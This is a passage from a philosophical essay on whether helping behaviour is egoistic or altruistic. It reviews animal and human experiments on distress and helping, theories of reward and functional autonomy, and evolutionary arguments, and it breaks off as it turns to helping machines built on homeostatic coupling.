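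The same goes for broader evidence that other people form part of how we think of ourselves. When psychologists ask people to answer "Who am I?" fifteen times, Westerners typically mention their own qualities and achievements, while people elsewhere more often mention groups and relationships. One of the encyclopedia's examples is "I am my father's youngest son". A man who gives this answer includes his father in his idea of himself, but he doesn't think he is his father.

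### What a merged helper would have to think

The philosopher May (2011) argues in *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging* that the merging of self and other can't provide a non-altruistic explanation of helping, whatever the experiments show. He looks for an ultimate desire and a belief that would together make sense of merging.

The simplest suggestion is that a woman watching Elaine wants only her own good, but believes that she exists in Elaine's body as well as her own. This would explain why she helps and make her motive egoistic. But she would be more or less deluded, and empathy would have to cause the delusion, since people who feel empathy help more. Cialdini and his colleagues themselves reject this reading. They say they wouldn't expect one person to feel the same sharp pain in the foot when the other stubs a toe.

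May objects to the suggestion that the woman has only a blurred idea of who is who. He doubts that people can represent a person as neither quite themselves nor quite someone else, but his main objection is about action. To pick up a cup of coffee, I need to represent it as being at some distance from me. Likewise, to take Elaine's place, the woman has to represent someone other than herself as getting the shocks. If her ultimate desire is for that person's good, she is an altruist. If she wants that person's good only as a means to her own, she is an ordinary egoist, and merging adds nothing to the explanation. If her ultimate desire is partly about Elaine and partly about herself, it is at least partly altruistic, which is incompatible with egoism.

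May also considers the idea that the woman sees some of her own *properties* in Elaine, but sharing a property with someone doesn't make that person's good one's own. In 1725 the philosopher Francis Hutcheson imagined and rejected a similar claim, that parents care about their children because "we only love our own likeness in them". For the motive to be egoistic, the shared property would have to be something like happiness, so that the woman regarded Elaine's happiness as literally her own. Yet people feel more concern even for those who share only their age, sex or background.

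Miyazono and Inarimori (2021), in *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification*, think that May reads Cialdini uncharitably. On their interpretation, the woman comes to think of herself and Elaine as members of one group, and wants Elaine to be well because Elaine's welfare is part of *our* welfare. This requires no strange beliefs and fits the "we" item well. They describe the resulting help as altruistic at the individual level and egoistic at the group level.

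That is a plausible account of much ordinary loyalty, but it doesn't support the view that people ultimately want only their own good. The woman's concern may still be conditional. A football supporter anxious about an injured striker may lose interest once the striker signs for another club. Such concern is an ultimate desire for the other's good only if it is for the striker and not just for the team.

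### Being affected by someone else

One person's state can strongly affect another's without either being confused about who is who. A mother whose son has a high fever may be unable to eat or sleep, but she still gives the medicine to him and not to herself.

Lo and colleagues review evidence that empathy blurs the boundary between self and other, and evidence that it depends on a clear one. In one study they cite, people who were generally more empathic were better at telling their own mental states from other people's. According to a model they describe, sharing someone's feeling is only emotional contagion until one recognises that the feeling comes from the other person.

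However, recognising that there are two people doesn't make anyone an altruist. The passenger who jingled his keys knew that the baby was someone else, and that was why he was annoyed with it. Homeostatic coupling likewise leaves two separate machines, even though it makes one machine's drive rise with the other's.

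## What happens when the helper's distress is dulled or avoided

In the escape experiments, people could get relief by leaving. A drug can relieve their distress while the sufferer is still in view, and several teams have used drugs to test whether calmer people help less.

Their results are easy to misread because the claim that distress causes people to help sounds like the claim that people help in order to end their distress. Suppose a smoke alarm wakes a woman and she puts out a fire. The noise caused her to act, since she would have slept on without it, but she didn't put out the fire to stop the noise. If she had wanted only quiet, she could have just taken out the battery.

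Distress might prompt a person to care about someone else. Three men who hear a boy crying in a clinic waiting room could respond differently. The first wants only to relieve his own distress. The second comes to care about the boy, but only because the crying upsets him first. The third would care about the boy even if he felt calm.

| | Relief-seeker | Cares only once upset | Cares anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
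| A sedative takes effect before the crying starts | Reads his newspaper | Reads his newspaper | Folds a boat |
| The crying upsets him, and he can then take a sedative or fold a boat | Takes the sedative | Folds a boat | Folds a boat |

If taking a sedative in advance makes people help less, distress was probably a cause of their helping, but the helper could still be either of the men who went on reading. To tell them apart, we would have to offer someone who is already upset a sedative they know will work, as an alternative to helping. We would learn more if a sedative calmed people without changing how much they helped, because people who aren't distressed can't be helping to end their distress, though they might be helping to prevent it.

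### Sedated rats

Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, used midazolam, a sedative given to people for anxiety. They kept male rats in pairs. In sessions over twelve days, they shut one rat from a pair in a plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam. The free rat could open the tube from outside. If it hadn't done so within 40 minutes, an experimenter opened the door halfway.

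One group of sixteen free rats received no injection. Before every session, four other groups of sixteen received an injection of saline, low-dose midazolam, high-dose midazolam, or nadolol, which reduces the body's arousal but doesn't reach the brain. Other rats, in groups of eight, found five chocolate chips in the tube instead of a cagemate. The table shows the average number of days, out of twelve, on which the rats opened the tube.

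| Injection | Cagemate in the tube | Chocolate in the tube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | Not tested |
| Saline | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | Not tested |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose of midazolam hardly ever freed a cagemate, but they opened the tube for chocolate on five days out of twelve, so they weren't too drowsy to work the door. Nadolol made little difference, which suggests that midazolam acted on anxiety in the brain and not on physical symptoms such as a racing heart.

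The low dose made almost no difference to the average. The comparison with chocolate is also odd, because rats given only saline opened the tube for chocolate on just two days. Midazolam seems to have made the rats keener on chocolate. Ben-Ami Bartal's team mention that drugs of this type can make food more palatable, and that the injections may have made the saline rats too nervous to open the tube. If the drug gave the rats an extra reason to open the tube for chocolate, this could have hidden a general loss of motivation caused by the drug. Such drugs can also interfere with oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, so the high dose may have weakened the rats' interest in their companions in some way other than by calming them.

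Even so, some kind of emotional arousal was probably among the causes of the helping, though more arousal did not mean more help. In another experiment, the team taped the tube shut for 40 minutes and measured how much the free rat's corticosterone, a stress hormone, rose during that time. They then ran the usual test for twelve days. The rats with the largest hormone responses were the slowest to free their cagemates, and the size of the response accounted for about half of the variation in average opening time. If rats open the tube to relieve their own stress, one might expect the most stressed rats to open it soonest.

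Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues suggest that helping is most likely at moderate levels of stress, because a rat that feels no stress has no reason to act and too much stress keeps it from acting well. This is plausible, but the evidence about low stress and the evidence about high stress come from different measures, and the team point out that a rat calmed by midazolam isn't the same as a rat with a weak hormone response.

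The free rats could neither leave the arena nor choose the drug, so we can't tell from these results what they wanted. In *Helping Behavior in Rats When an Escape Alternative Is Present*, Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues (2019) gave rats something closer to Batson's easy escape, a dark compartment next to a bright arena. Nearly all the rats still learned to free their cagemates, but they took longer when they could retreat. They may have taken longer because relief was part of what they wanted, or just because rats like the dark.

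### Wanting company

A wish for company can't be the whole reason a rat opens the tube, because some rats open it even when doing so takes them further from the trapped rat. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, tested this by putting a clear divider in the arena, so that the freed rat came out on the far side. Five of eight rats regularly released a cagemate, four of eight released a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, and none of eight learned to open an empty tube. In a later group, 31 of 56 regularly released the trapped rat.

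In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found that without the divider, 33 of 47 rats regularly freed rats of a familiar strain, but only 5 of 24 did so for an unfamiliar one. The trapped rats' alarm calls were much the same in both cases, which counts against the idea that rats open the door simply to stop an unpleasant noise. Perhaps a stranger's trouble bothers them as much as a cagemate's, but they would rather not share an arena with the stranger afterwards. That is a guess, but it would explain why the divider made such a difference.

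The divider doesn't rule out the possibility that the free rat acts to relieve its own distress. The trapped rat is freed whichever side of the divider it comes out on, so a free rat that found the trapped rat's struggles upsetting would feel better either way.

### Mice that groom the injured and the unconscious

In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a process that looks rather like a thermostat's. They injected a painful component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't lick itself. Its cagemate groomed it and licked the sore spot. The cagemate groomed less when the researchers numbed the injury. It also groomed less when they gave only the cagemate a drug that blocks a receptor involved in starting the stress response.

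Cagemates that could see the injured mouse through a divider but not touch it had higher corticosterone than those that could groom it. Among pairs that could touch, the more the cagemate groomed, the lower the hormone was in both mice after half an hour. Stress therefore seems to make a mouse groom its injured companion, and the grooming seems to lower stress in both.

In *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the experiments, Fadok (2026) accepts that they support this picture, but adds that a hormone level measured at the end of a session can't show what either animal felt from moment to moment. He also notes that sharing another's distress can make an animal withdraw instead of help.

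Geng's mice behaved as a relief-seeking mouse would, but a mouse that wanted its cagemate to get better would behave the same way. It too would presumably calm down as the cagemate recovered and find it stressful to be stuck behind a divider. Grooming isn't a reliable sign of either motive. When the researchers used light to activate certain neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, mice groomed companions that had nothing wrong with them, and mice that were alone made licking movements.

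An unconscious mouse shows no pain for a companion to catch, so it resembles the unconscious accident victim in Batson's reply to de Waal. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that mice repeatedly pulled at the tongues of anaesthetised cagemates, which then woke sooner. *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* (Sun, Wu and Hong, 2025) found that mice groomed the faces and mouths of unresponsive mice, which sped their recovery.

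Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, questions whether mice that pull at the tongues of unconscious cagemates are trying to rescue them. He discusses a third study that reported this behaviour, by Wenjian Sun and colleagues (2025). He points out that the unresponsive mice in that study lay on their backs, as did the dead mice that got similar treatment, while the "sleeping" mice that got little attention lay on their bellies. Mice rarely lie on their backs, and an upturned open mouth may be enough to make another mouse start cleaning it. He adds that if we credit mice with a wish to rescue their companions, we should also credit them with murderous intentions when they eat one another. Cao's mice, however, did not pull at the tongues of dead mice, which doesn't quite agree with Wenjian Sun's results. Cao and colleagues themselves allow that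 the helper's own distress may drive rescue behaviour.

Some female mice will also cross water, which mice avoid, to fetch pups. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, placed three pups on the far side of a shallow pool. Even when the water was 20 millimetres deep, about half the females, including some virgins, fetched at least one pup. Idle curiosity is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a mouse could still be fetching the pups because it dislikes their being out of the nest more than it dislikes getting wet.

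Opening a tube to free a cagemate may not be a friendly act. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (2019) attributes it to the mice's interest in the tube, though Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, found that rats opened a tube more often and sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. But *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice* (2026) reports that some mutant mice freed a cagemate and then attacked or ignored it. The paper acknowledges that a mouse could release a cagemate because it wants to help, because it is anxious about the cagemate, or because it wants the distress signals to end, and adds that such anxiety is a component of empathy. That may be true if "empathy" includes catching another's feelings, but it doesn't tell us whether the mouse wants what is good for its cagemate.

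Researchers could learn more from animals that help a companion who isn't in trouble. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, covered 37 helping studies, and all of them used something unpleasant, such as a tube, water or electric shocks.

### A sham painkiller

People can report what they feel, so an experimenter can check whether a drug has dulled it. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) gave 45 people a placebo pill. A medical student playing the study's doctor told them it was a powerful painkiller, and the experimenters secretly adjusted some test shocks to make it seem to work. Another 45 people got no pill.

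Each participant then made 75 choices about a partner, who was really working for the experimenters. If the participant rested, the partner would supposedly get six very painful shocks. If the participant squeezed a handle hard enough, which took 30 to 70 per cent of their full strength, the partner would be spared one to five of the shocks.

People who had taken the pill chose to help less often when their effort would spare the partner a single shock, but the groups didn't differ reliably when helping would prevent more than one. Those who had taken the pill also squeezed very slightly less hard when they did help (0.43 against 0.44 on the team's measure). They worked as hard as the others in a single trial for a cash bonus, so the pill doesn't seem to have made them lazy.

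This is weak evidence that dulling people's distress reduces their help, because the pill made their own shocks hurt less but did not noticeably dull their distress at the partner's pain. They rated the partner's shocks about as painful and as unpleasant to watch as the other group did. The team had predicted a difference, and earlier experiments with a similar design had found moderate effects on such ratings, but here the effects were close to zero.

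When the team compared individuals, those who rated their own shocks as milder also found their partner's shocks less unpleasant, and those who found their partner's shocks less unpleasant helped less. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the pill reduced help by making people share less of the partner's feeling. But they hadn't planned this analysis, and they measured each person's response to the pill by how far their rating of their own pain fell below 7. Someone who gives low ratings to everything would therefore seem both to have responded to the pill and to be unmoved by the partner's pain. The team also replaced people who doubted the pill, so those who took it may have been more trusting than those who didn't.

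If a better experiment found that distress and helping both dropped sharply, the calmer participants might have lost their reason to seek relief, or might never have come to care about the partner. Disabling the coupling in a simulated agent leaves the same uncertainty. An experimenter would learn more by waiting until a participant was upset and then offering a pill that would let them watch in comfort.

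### Avoiding the feeling

People often avoid distress by not looking. Zaki (2014), in *Empathy*, argues that people regulate how much they share and understand of what others feel. They have reasons to avoid empathy, since suffering is unpleasant to share, and empathy may lead them to spend money or time and gets in the way of beating a rival. They also have reasons to seek it, since it can bring pleasant feelings, closeness to others and a good reputation. They can choose which situations to enter, where to direct their attention, and how to interpret what they see. Hobbes could have crossed the Strand before he reached the old beggar, studied a shop window as he passed, or decided that the man was a fraud.

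Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd tested one of these motives in *Empathy Avoidance* (1994). Students chose between hearing two versions of a homeless man's appeal, one designed to arouse empathy. Those who knew they would be asked for a lot of help chose that version less often than those who expected a small request or none.

The students apparently expected that if they felt for the man they would end up helping him, and they didn't want to. This supports the claim that the feeling *causes* help, at least in people's own opinion. It doesn't show that the aim of helping is relief, even though people who avoid a feeling evidently don't want to have it. A man might stay away from the dogs' home because he knows he would come back with a dog, and he wants to protect his carpets and free time. It doesn't follow that if he did bring a dog home, he would feed it only to relieve his own distress.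 Shaw's students, similarly, chose before they had heard the man's story, so their choice shows what they wanted before they felt anything for him. They may also have been like the participants in Batson's high-cost experiment, whose concern wasn't strong enough to make them accept painful shocks.

Avoidance is stronger evidence that someone is seeking relief if it begins after they have come to feel for the sufferer. If a woman learns that her brother is ill and then stops answering his calls because they upset her, she is acting to relieve her own distress. She may still care about him, as the father who took a sleeping pill cared about his son, but that concern isn't guiding her actions.

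Some avoidance has little to do with distress or the demands of helping. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), by Daryl Cameron and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which people repeatedly chose between sharing the feelings of a person in a photograph and merely describing the person. They tended to prefer describing, even though nobody was going to ask them for anything. They found empathising harder and thought they were worse at it, and when the researchers made them feel more capable of it, the preference disappeared. So a person who turns away from a stranger's feelings may be avoiding mental work. The photographs showed strangers, though, and people may find it harder to turn away from someone they know.

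### Concern, distress and compassion training

If people help to end their own distress, easily distressed people should help a lot, at least when they can't get away. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues examined this in *Empathic Concern Drives Costly Altruism* (2015). Participants could give up money to spare another person electric shocks. People who said they tend to feel concern for others gave up more, but a tendency to feel personal distress didn't predict how much people gave up.

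This fits Batson's view that the two feelings lead to different motives. But questionnaires about people's general tendencies don't measure what they felt while deciding. In Hartmann's study, participants who found the partner's shocks more unpleasant helped more. This seems to point the other way, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.22), and "unpleasant" could mean either feeling sorry for the partner or wanting the experience to end.

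*Empathy and Compassion* (Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki, 2014) describes attempts to change these feelings through training. People who practised sharing others' suffering felt worse when they watched films of people in distress. When they later practised compassion, mostly by meditating on warm wishes for themselves and others, their negative feelings subsided and they reported more positive ones. In a separate experiment, people who took a short compassion course helped strangers more in a computer game than people who practised a memory technique.

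The sedated rats grew calmer and helped less, whereas compassion training seems to make people calmer and more helpful. Aversive-arousal reduction doesn't easily explain the training result, because it implies that people with less distress to relieve have less reason to help. Perhaps midazolam only removed the rats' distress, while the training replaced people's distress with a warmer feeling towards the sufferer.

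An egoist can reply that the trained people helped because they had learned to enjoy feeling kind. The training studies don't rule this out, because they gave no one a way to get the warm feeling without helping. The drop in distress and the rise in helping also came from different experiments. In the films experiment, everyone practised sharing suffering before they practised compassion, so some of the recovery may have come with time. People who sign up for a compassion course also know what their teachers hope to see, which may have made them more likely to help a stranger in a computer game.

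## Whether the origin of a concern makes it selfish

Suppose that a compassion course really does leave people wanting strangers to be well for the strangers' own sake. Suppose too that it works by reward, so that each time a student wishes a stranger well she gets a warm feeling, and the wish grows a little stronger. An egoist can grant that she has the wish and object to where she got it:

1. If a process that serves the self produces a concern, that concern is selfish.
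2. Reward learning and self-regulation serve the self.
3. So any concern that they produce is selfish.

If a concern is selfish whenever it originated in reward, even perfect experiments by Batson could not have refuted egoism. Such experiments show at most what people want, not how they came to want it, and nearly everyone's kindness presumably developed partly through reward.

A desire doesn't generally have the same purpose as whatever produced it. A firm that pays its salesmen on commission to benefit its shareholders may give the salesmen a lasting love of money. Nobody would call that greed altruistic, even though the process that produced it serves other people. It is therefore hard to see why a desire should count as selfish just because the process that produced it serves the self.

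The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism makes a similar point about a soldier who wants to save others. Perhaps he would never have wanted this if saving others hadn't been connected with his own welfare in the past. But he still wants to save them now, and he may die doing it.

### Slote's selfish drives

The philosopher Michael Slote gave the egoist something stronger than premise 1 in *An Empirical Basis for Psychological Egoism* (1964). He drew on behaviourist learning theories like Clark Hull's, in which people are born with a few basic drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and acquire all their other motives from these by reinforcement. For example, a baby gets milk and warmth from his mother, so he comes to like having her near. Later he finds that she is kinder when she is pleased, so he begins to want to please her. Eventually he may simply want her to be happy.

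Slote can allow that the grown man wants his mother to be happy and has no hidden further goal, such as getting milk. His view is egoistic because it claims that such a desire lasts only while it stays connected to the satisfaction of the basic drives, which are selfish. A concern that depends on selfish drives for as long as it lasts seems closer to being selfish itself than one that merely began in self-interest.

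Reward can strengthen a desire only if somebody already has it. Piccinini and Schulz (2018) point out in *The Ways of Altruism* that a chain of rewards must therefore end in a desire that reward did not produce. Slote could say that the child first wanted his mother to be happy because happy mothers hand out biscuits, and that he gradually stopped thinking about the biscuits. Piccinini and Schulz doubt that many desires to help start this way, since animals and people seldom have enough information to work out whether helping will benefit them. But a small child who gets his biscuits from one person probably has enough information to work this out.

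### Motives that outlive their causes

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives often outlive whatever produced them. He called this **functional autonomy**. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, but still longs for the sea. Another is a mother who doesn't want her baby. At first she looks after it because she fears what the neighbours will say, or hopes it will support her in old age. With practice she comes to love it and forgets her earlier reasons. Allport compared such motives to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer depends on it for nourishment.

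If Allport is right, Slote's claim about dependence is false for at least some desires. But a follower of Slote can find a reward in each example. The banker enjoys his daydreams about the sea, and the baby smiles at its mother. To show that a motive is autonomous, one would have to take away everything that might be rewarding it and see whether it lasts. The encyclopedia's entry on egoism says that egoists haven't produced evidence that people's other desires soon fade once they are no longer connected with the person's own welfare.

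Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an experimenter has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. They do it without being asked, with no parent present and for no reward. Some evidence also suggests that rewarding children for helping makes them less inclined to help, which counts against the idea that such rewards sustained the desire. A less visible reward is still possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the children may have been rewarded for helping in the past or may have wanted approval.

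Piccinini and Schulz predict that if experimenters rewarded people for wanting to help, or gave unrelated people the hormone oxytocin to strengthen the bonds between them, the disposition to help would last long after the encouragement stopped. That would support Allport, at least for external rewards.

### If the reward has to continue

Suppose, though, that Slote is right and concern ends without reward. Three women each visit an old man once a week and come home cheerful. Then he has a stroke and can no longer talk or smile, although he is still glad of company, and a doctor warns the women that they won't enjoy their visits any more. The first woman visits in order to be cheered up. The second wants him to have company, but her desire lasts only if it is rewarded. The third also wants him to have company, and her desire is autonomous, meaning that it lasts without reward.

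A simple rule from learning theory moves the strength of a desire a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest reward:

new strength = old strength + *a* × (reward − old strength)

Suppose *a* is 0.1, each desire starts at a strength of 10, and the reward falls from 10 to 0. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| | Before the stroke | After the doctor's warning | After 7 cheerless visits | After 20 cheerless visits |
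|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to be cheered up | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants him to have company, with reward keeping the desire up | 10 | 10 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Wants him to have company, autonomously | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first woman's desire to visit disappears as soon as her belief changes, because she wanted to visit only as a means of being cheered up. The second woman also believes the doctor, but that wasn't why she visited, so the warning gives her no reason to stay at home. Her desire fades because of what happens to her afterwards. She would also have passed the mood experiments, since the promise of another treat wouldn't have kept her away from him.

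The second woman's concern is therefore genuine for as long as it lasts, even though it depends on something good for her. A father who went without sleep for a week might stop caring about anything, including his children, but that doesn't mean he loves them for the sake of sleep.

The old man still has reason to complain, because by winter she has mostly stopped coming. A concern that needs reward is less dependable than one that doesn't, and this may matter much more to him than what she ultimately wanted. Most experiments like Batson's were over within an hour, so they couldn't have detected the difference between the second woman and the third.

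### Two kinds of hedonism

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, names the views that the table separates. **Inferential hedonism** is the traditional view that people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. According to **reinforcement hedonism**, people can have ultimate desires for all sorts of things, including the welfare of others, but these desires persist only because they are associated with pleasure. People needn't have any beliefs about the association.

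People often enjoy having a desire satisfied, but they may also enjoy just imagining it satisfied. Garson needs this second source of pleasure because some desires last a lifetime without ever being satisfied, like a monk's desire for sex or someone's desire for world peace.

He gives an example in which reinforcement hedonism could be true and inferential hedonism false. A man badly wants revenge and enjoys picturing it, but knows that he probably wouldn't enjoy carrying it out. His desire therefore can't come from a belief that revenge will please him, but the pleasure of imagining it may sustain the desire.

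The same can happen with kindness. Suppose a man leaves his money to a hospice and likes to think of the patients it will make comfortable. He doesn't expect to feel anything once he is dead. If he made the will for the sake of the pleasant thoughts he has now, as an inferential hedonist will say, he ought not to mind the prospect of his solicitor tearing it up without telling him. Most people in his position would mind very much. He might lose interest in the hospice after a year or two if the pleasant thoughts stopped, and that is all a reinforcement hedonist claims.

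Garson finds support in an experiment by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who let rats drink sugar water and made them feel sick some hours later. The rats kept seeking the sugar water, apparently unaware that it would now make them sick. When they tasted it again, they felt sick at once and quickly stopped wanting it. On Dickinson's theory, pleasure and pain strengthen some of an animal's goals and weaken others, which keeps those goals in line with its body's needs. This can happen without the animal aiming at pleasure.

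But an inferential hedonist can explain the rats' behaviour too. The rats may have wanted pleasure all along, and tasting the sugar water corrected their belief about where to find it. Garson agrees that Dickinson's work doesn't favour one kind of hedonism over the other. He still counts it as support for reinforcement hedonism because he thinks there are other grounds for rejecting the inferential kind.

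He also admits he can't show that pleasure is the *only* thing that keeps ultimate desires going. Drug addicts may be a counterexample. Repeated use seems to make the brain's dopamine system oversensitive, so addicts keep wanting the drug long after it has stopped giving them much pleasure. But nobody has documented a person who strongly wants something and expects no pleasure from it at all.

Garson recommends his view as a compromise. Butler could accept it because it allows that people can want things other than pleasure, and so could Jeremy Bentham, who called pain and pleasure mankind's "two sovereign masters". But as a compromise between egoism and altruism, it grants almost all of the altruist's position. A reinforcement hedonist can accept that people ultimately want one another's good, and adds only that such desires wouldn't last if they brought no pleasure.

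### How evolution might have made parents care

Garson rejects inferential hedonism mainly on grounds drawn from Sober and Wilson's *Unto Others*. Natural selection has led parents typically to care for their young, and it could have done so in either of two ways. A parent might want her children to be well for their own sake. Or she might be a relief-seeker, who ultimately wants only her own pleasure and freedom from pain but has a nervous system that makes her suffer when her children suffer.

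Sober and Wilson ask which design was more likely to evolve. They first consider whether both were *available*, meaning that the right mutations would have turned up. They think the designs are about equal in this respect, since both use beliefs and desires. Neither should use more energy than the other. Garson illustrates this by saying that the thought "you eat ice cream" shouldn't take more calories than the thought "I eat ice cream". That leaves *reliability*, where Sober and Wilson think direct care is better because it has fewer parts that can fail.

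Suppose that a toddler falls into a pond and his mother sees it. If she cares about him directly, she needs only one more mental step, which is to want him out. If she is a relief-seeker, she must become distressed, believe that pulling him out will end her distress, and as a result want to pull him out. If each step works 99 times in 100, the direct carer fails about once in 100 such accidents and the relief-seeker about three times. A mother with both motives would still be an altruist, and she would fail only about three times in 10,000 if the motives fail independently.

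The weakest part of the relief-seeking design is the belief, which a mother might lose if she discovered earplugs.

Stich (2007), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, attacked this part of the argument. Ordinary beliefs change with the evidence, but people may also have built-in, belief-like states that no evidence can change, which Stich calls sub-doxastic states. If a mother has a fixed belief of this kind that only her baby's comfort will bring her relief, she won't be tempted to use the earplugs beside the bed. She will look after the baby as reliably as an altruist would, so natural selection won't favor either of them over the other.

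A mother like this would also pass any test in which an experimenter offers her an easy escape, because she wouldn't really believe in the escape. If Batson's participants had such fixed beliefs, we would learn little from his experiments. But participants who felt little concern for Elaine left when they could, so the belief would have to become active only in people who felt concern. Evolution might well have given parents a special belief about their own babies, but it is harder to see why anyone would have one about a student they have known for less than an hour.

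Garson replies that Stich's argument reduces the difference in reliability but doesn't eliminate it. The relief-seeking mother still has an extra part, the fixed belief, and a mutation could prevent it from developing. Even a very small difference in fitness can matter over many generations.

That is true, but the claim about availability seems less secure than the claim about reliability. Natural selection modifies existing animals. If the ancestors of caring parents could already feel pain and avoid it, making a baby's cry painful to them may have required fewer changes than giving them a new ultimate desire. In that case, the less reliable design could have come first and been good enough. Stich also objected that natural selection doesn't guarantee the better of two designs.

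In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, Schulz (2011) answered Stich on Sober and Wilson's behalf. He later put more weight on efficiency. A parent who wants only her own comfort has to work out how each of her children's troubles will affect it, while a parent who wants her children to be well can skip this step and help them. The saving is greater with people other than her children, because it can be very hard to calculate whether helping them will benefit her. That depends, among other things, on whether they are likely to return the favour and whether others will punish those who don't help. This version of the argument requires only that the egoist has more thinking to do, not that anything goes wrong in her mind. It is weaker against Stich's mother, because her belief never changes and so leaves her very little to work out.

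Evolutionary arguments of this kind give some support to the view that altruism exists, at least between parents and children, but they are far from decisive. Even if they failed altogether, it wouldn't follow that people are egoists. *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (Stich, 2015) raises the possibility that altruism exists but evolution doesn't explain it.

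These considerations don't count against reinforcement hedonism either. Sober and Wilson could treat their two designs as needing equal resources because the designs differ only in what the parent wants. Reinforcement hedonism and its rivals differ in the mechanisms that maintain desires, and nobody knows which mechanisms need fewer resources to run.

### Sorting desires by content and origin

Sober and Wilson's argument is about the *content* of a parent's desires, and Slote's is about what produces and maintains desires. Piccinini and Schulz think that a classification of motives for helping should include both. They call the origin of a desire egoistic if the mechanism behind it evolved only because it increased its owner's own reproductive success. They call the origin altruistic if the mechanism evolved at least partly because it increased the success of others. A desire can also have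 a neutral origin, for example as an accidental by-product. This gives four kinds of motive:

| Motive | What the desire is for | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical altruism | Another's good | Altruistic or neutral, chiefly innate dispositions | A father hears his baby cry and wants to soothe her |
| Non-classical altruism | Another's good | Egoistic, chiefly learning by reward | A soldier has come to care about his comrades through training and combat |
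| Impersonal agency | Neither one's own good nor another's | Any | A man joins the fight against his town's enemies for the adventure, and so protects his neighbours |
| Egoism | One's own good | Any | A baker serves a stranger in order to earn a living |

The soldier is the relevant case for the argument from origins. Piccinini and Schulz count learning by reward as egoistic because even solitary animals as simple as sea slugs do it, so it can't have evolved to benefit companions. This reasoning is probably the best defence of premise 2. But they still classify the soldier as an altruist, which amounts to rejecting premise 1.

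Their companion paper, *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, can obscure this by describing non-classical altruism as ultimate desires to help "for the sake of the organism providing the help". That phrase is about why the capacity to learn such desires evolved, and the soldier himself still wants his friend to live for the friend's sake.

Who belongs in the second row is also somewhat unclear. Piccinini and Schulz define non-classical altruism as acting on *ultimate* desires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Schulz co-wrote says their approach also includes desires for another's good that a person derives from a desire for his own. On that reading, the relief-seeker in the clinic would be a non-classical altruist. The original definition, which makes him an egoist, seems better because the broader one would group people who would take the earplugs with people who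 wouldn't.

Piccinini and Schulz expect classical altruism where helping nearly always brings an evolutionary benefit and the need is easy to recognise, but the right way to help varies too much for a reflex. Their main example is helping needy offspring. They expect non-classical altruism where the benefit of helping depends on which animals are in the group. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats live in groups whose members sometimes take without giving. An animal born with a fixed desire to help everyone in such a group would be easy to exploit, so it does better if it can learn whom to help.

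They conclude that the difference between altruism and egoism is narrower, and perhaps less morally important, than philosophers have supposed. This is plausible for the father and the soldier, who might each die for someone else, but much less plausible for the soldier and the baker.

### Helping without wanting to

All four motives involve desires, but Gęsiarz and Crockett's habitual and "Pavlovian" systems are supposed to produce help without any. A habit can continue after the rewards that formed it have stopped. Allport's mother has a new aim, so her functional autonomy differs from pure habit, which may look similar but involves no aim.

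One way to tell a habit from a desire is to suddenly change what the action achieves. Suppose a woman has visited an old man every Thursday for years, and one week he moves to a flat across town. If she is acting on a desire for him to have company, she will go to the new flat. If she goes to his old address instead, she is acting out of habit. She may also care about him, since even devoted people can be absent-minded.

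The Pavlovian system's responses are more like reflexes. Piccinini and Schulz hold that reflexes are neither egoistic nor altruistic, because nothing in them represents a goal. Their example is a cow, which benefits people by giving milk reflexively, without any motive to do so. An urge to help a particular person, by contrast, counts as a desire even if the person who has it doesn't deliberate.

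Egoists often treat self-interest as the default explanation when nobody can prove an altruistic one. Piccinini and Schulz argue that automatic behaviour is a better default, because it evolved before desires did and evolves more easily. Bacteria and insects, for example, help one another without wanting anything.

Mandeville's rescuer might therefore have had no motive. If his arm shot out before he had formed any aim, he wasn't acting for his own sake, as Mandeville claimed, or out of concern for the baby. But if he reached round a fireguard to get to the baby, he was probably pursuing a goal, and it makes sense to ask whether he was seeking the baby's good or his own.

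## How homeostatic coupling makes a machine help

We can't observe what motivated Mandeville's rescuer, but engineers who build a helping machine choose what motivates it. In homeostatic coupling, they make its drive depend on another machine's. The idea grew out of a proposal to build robots that could come to harm.

### Machines that can come to harm

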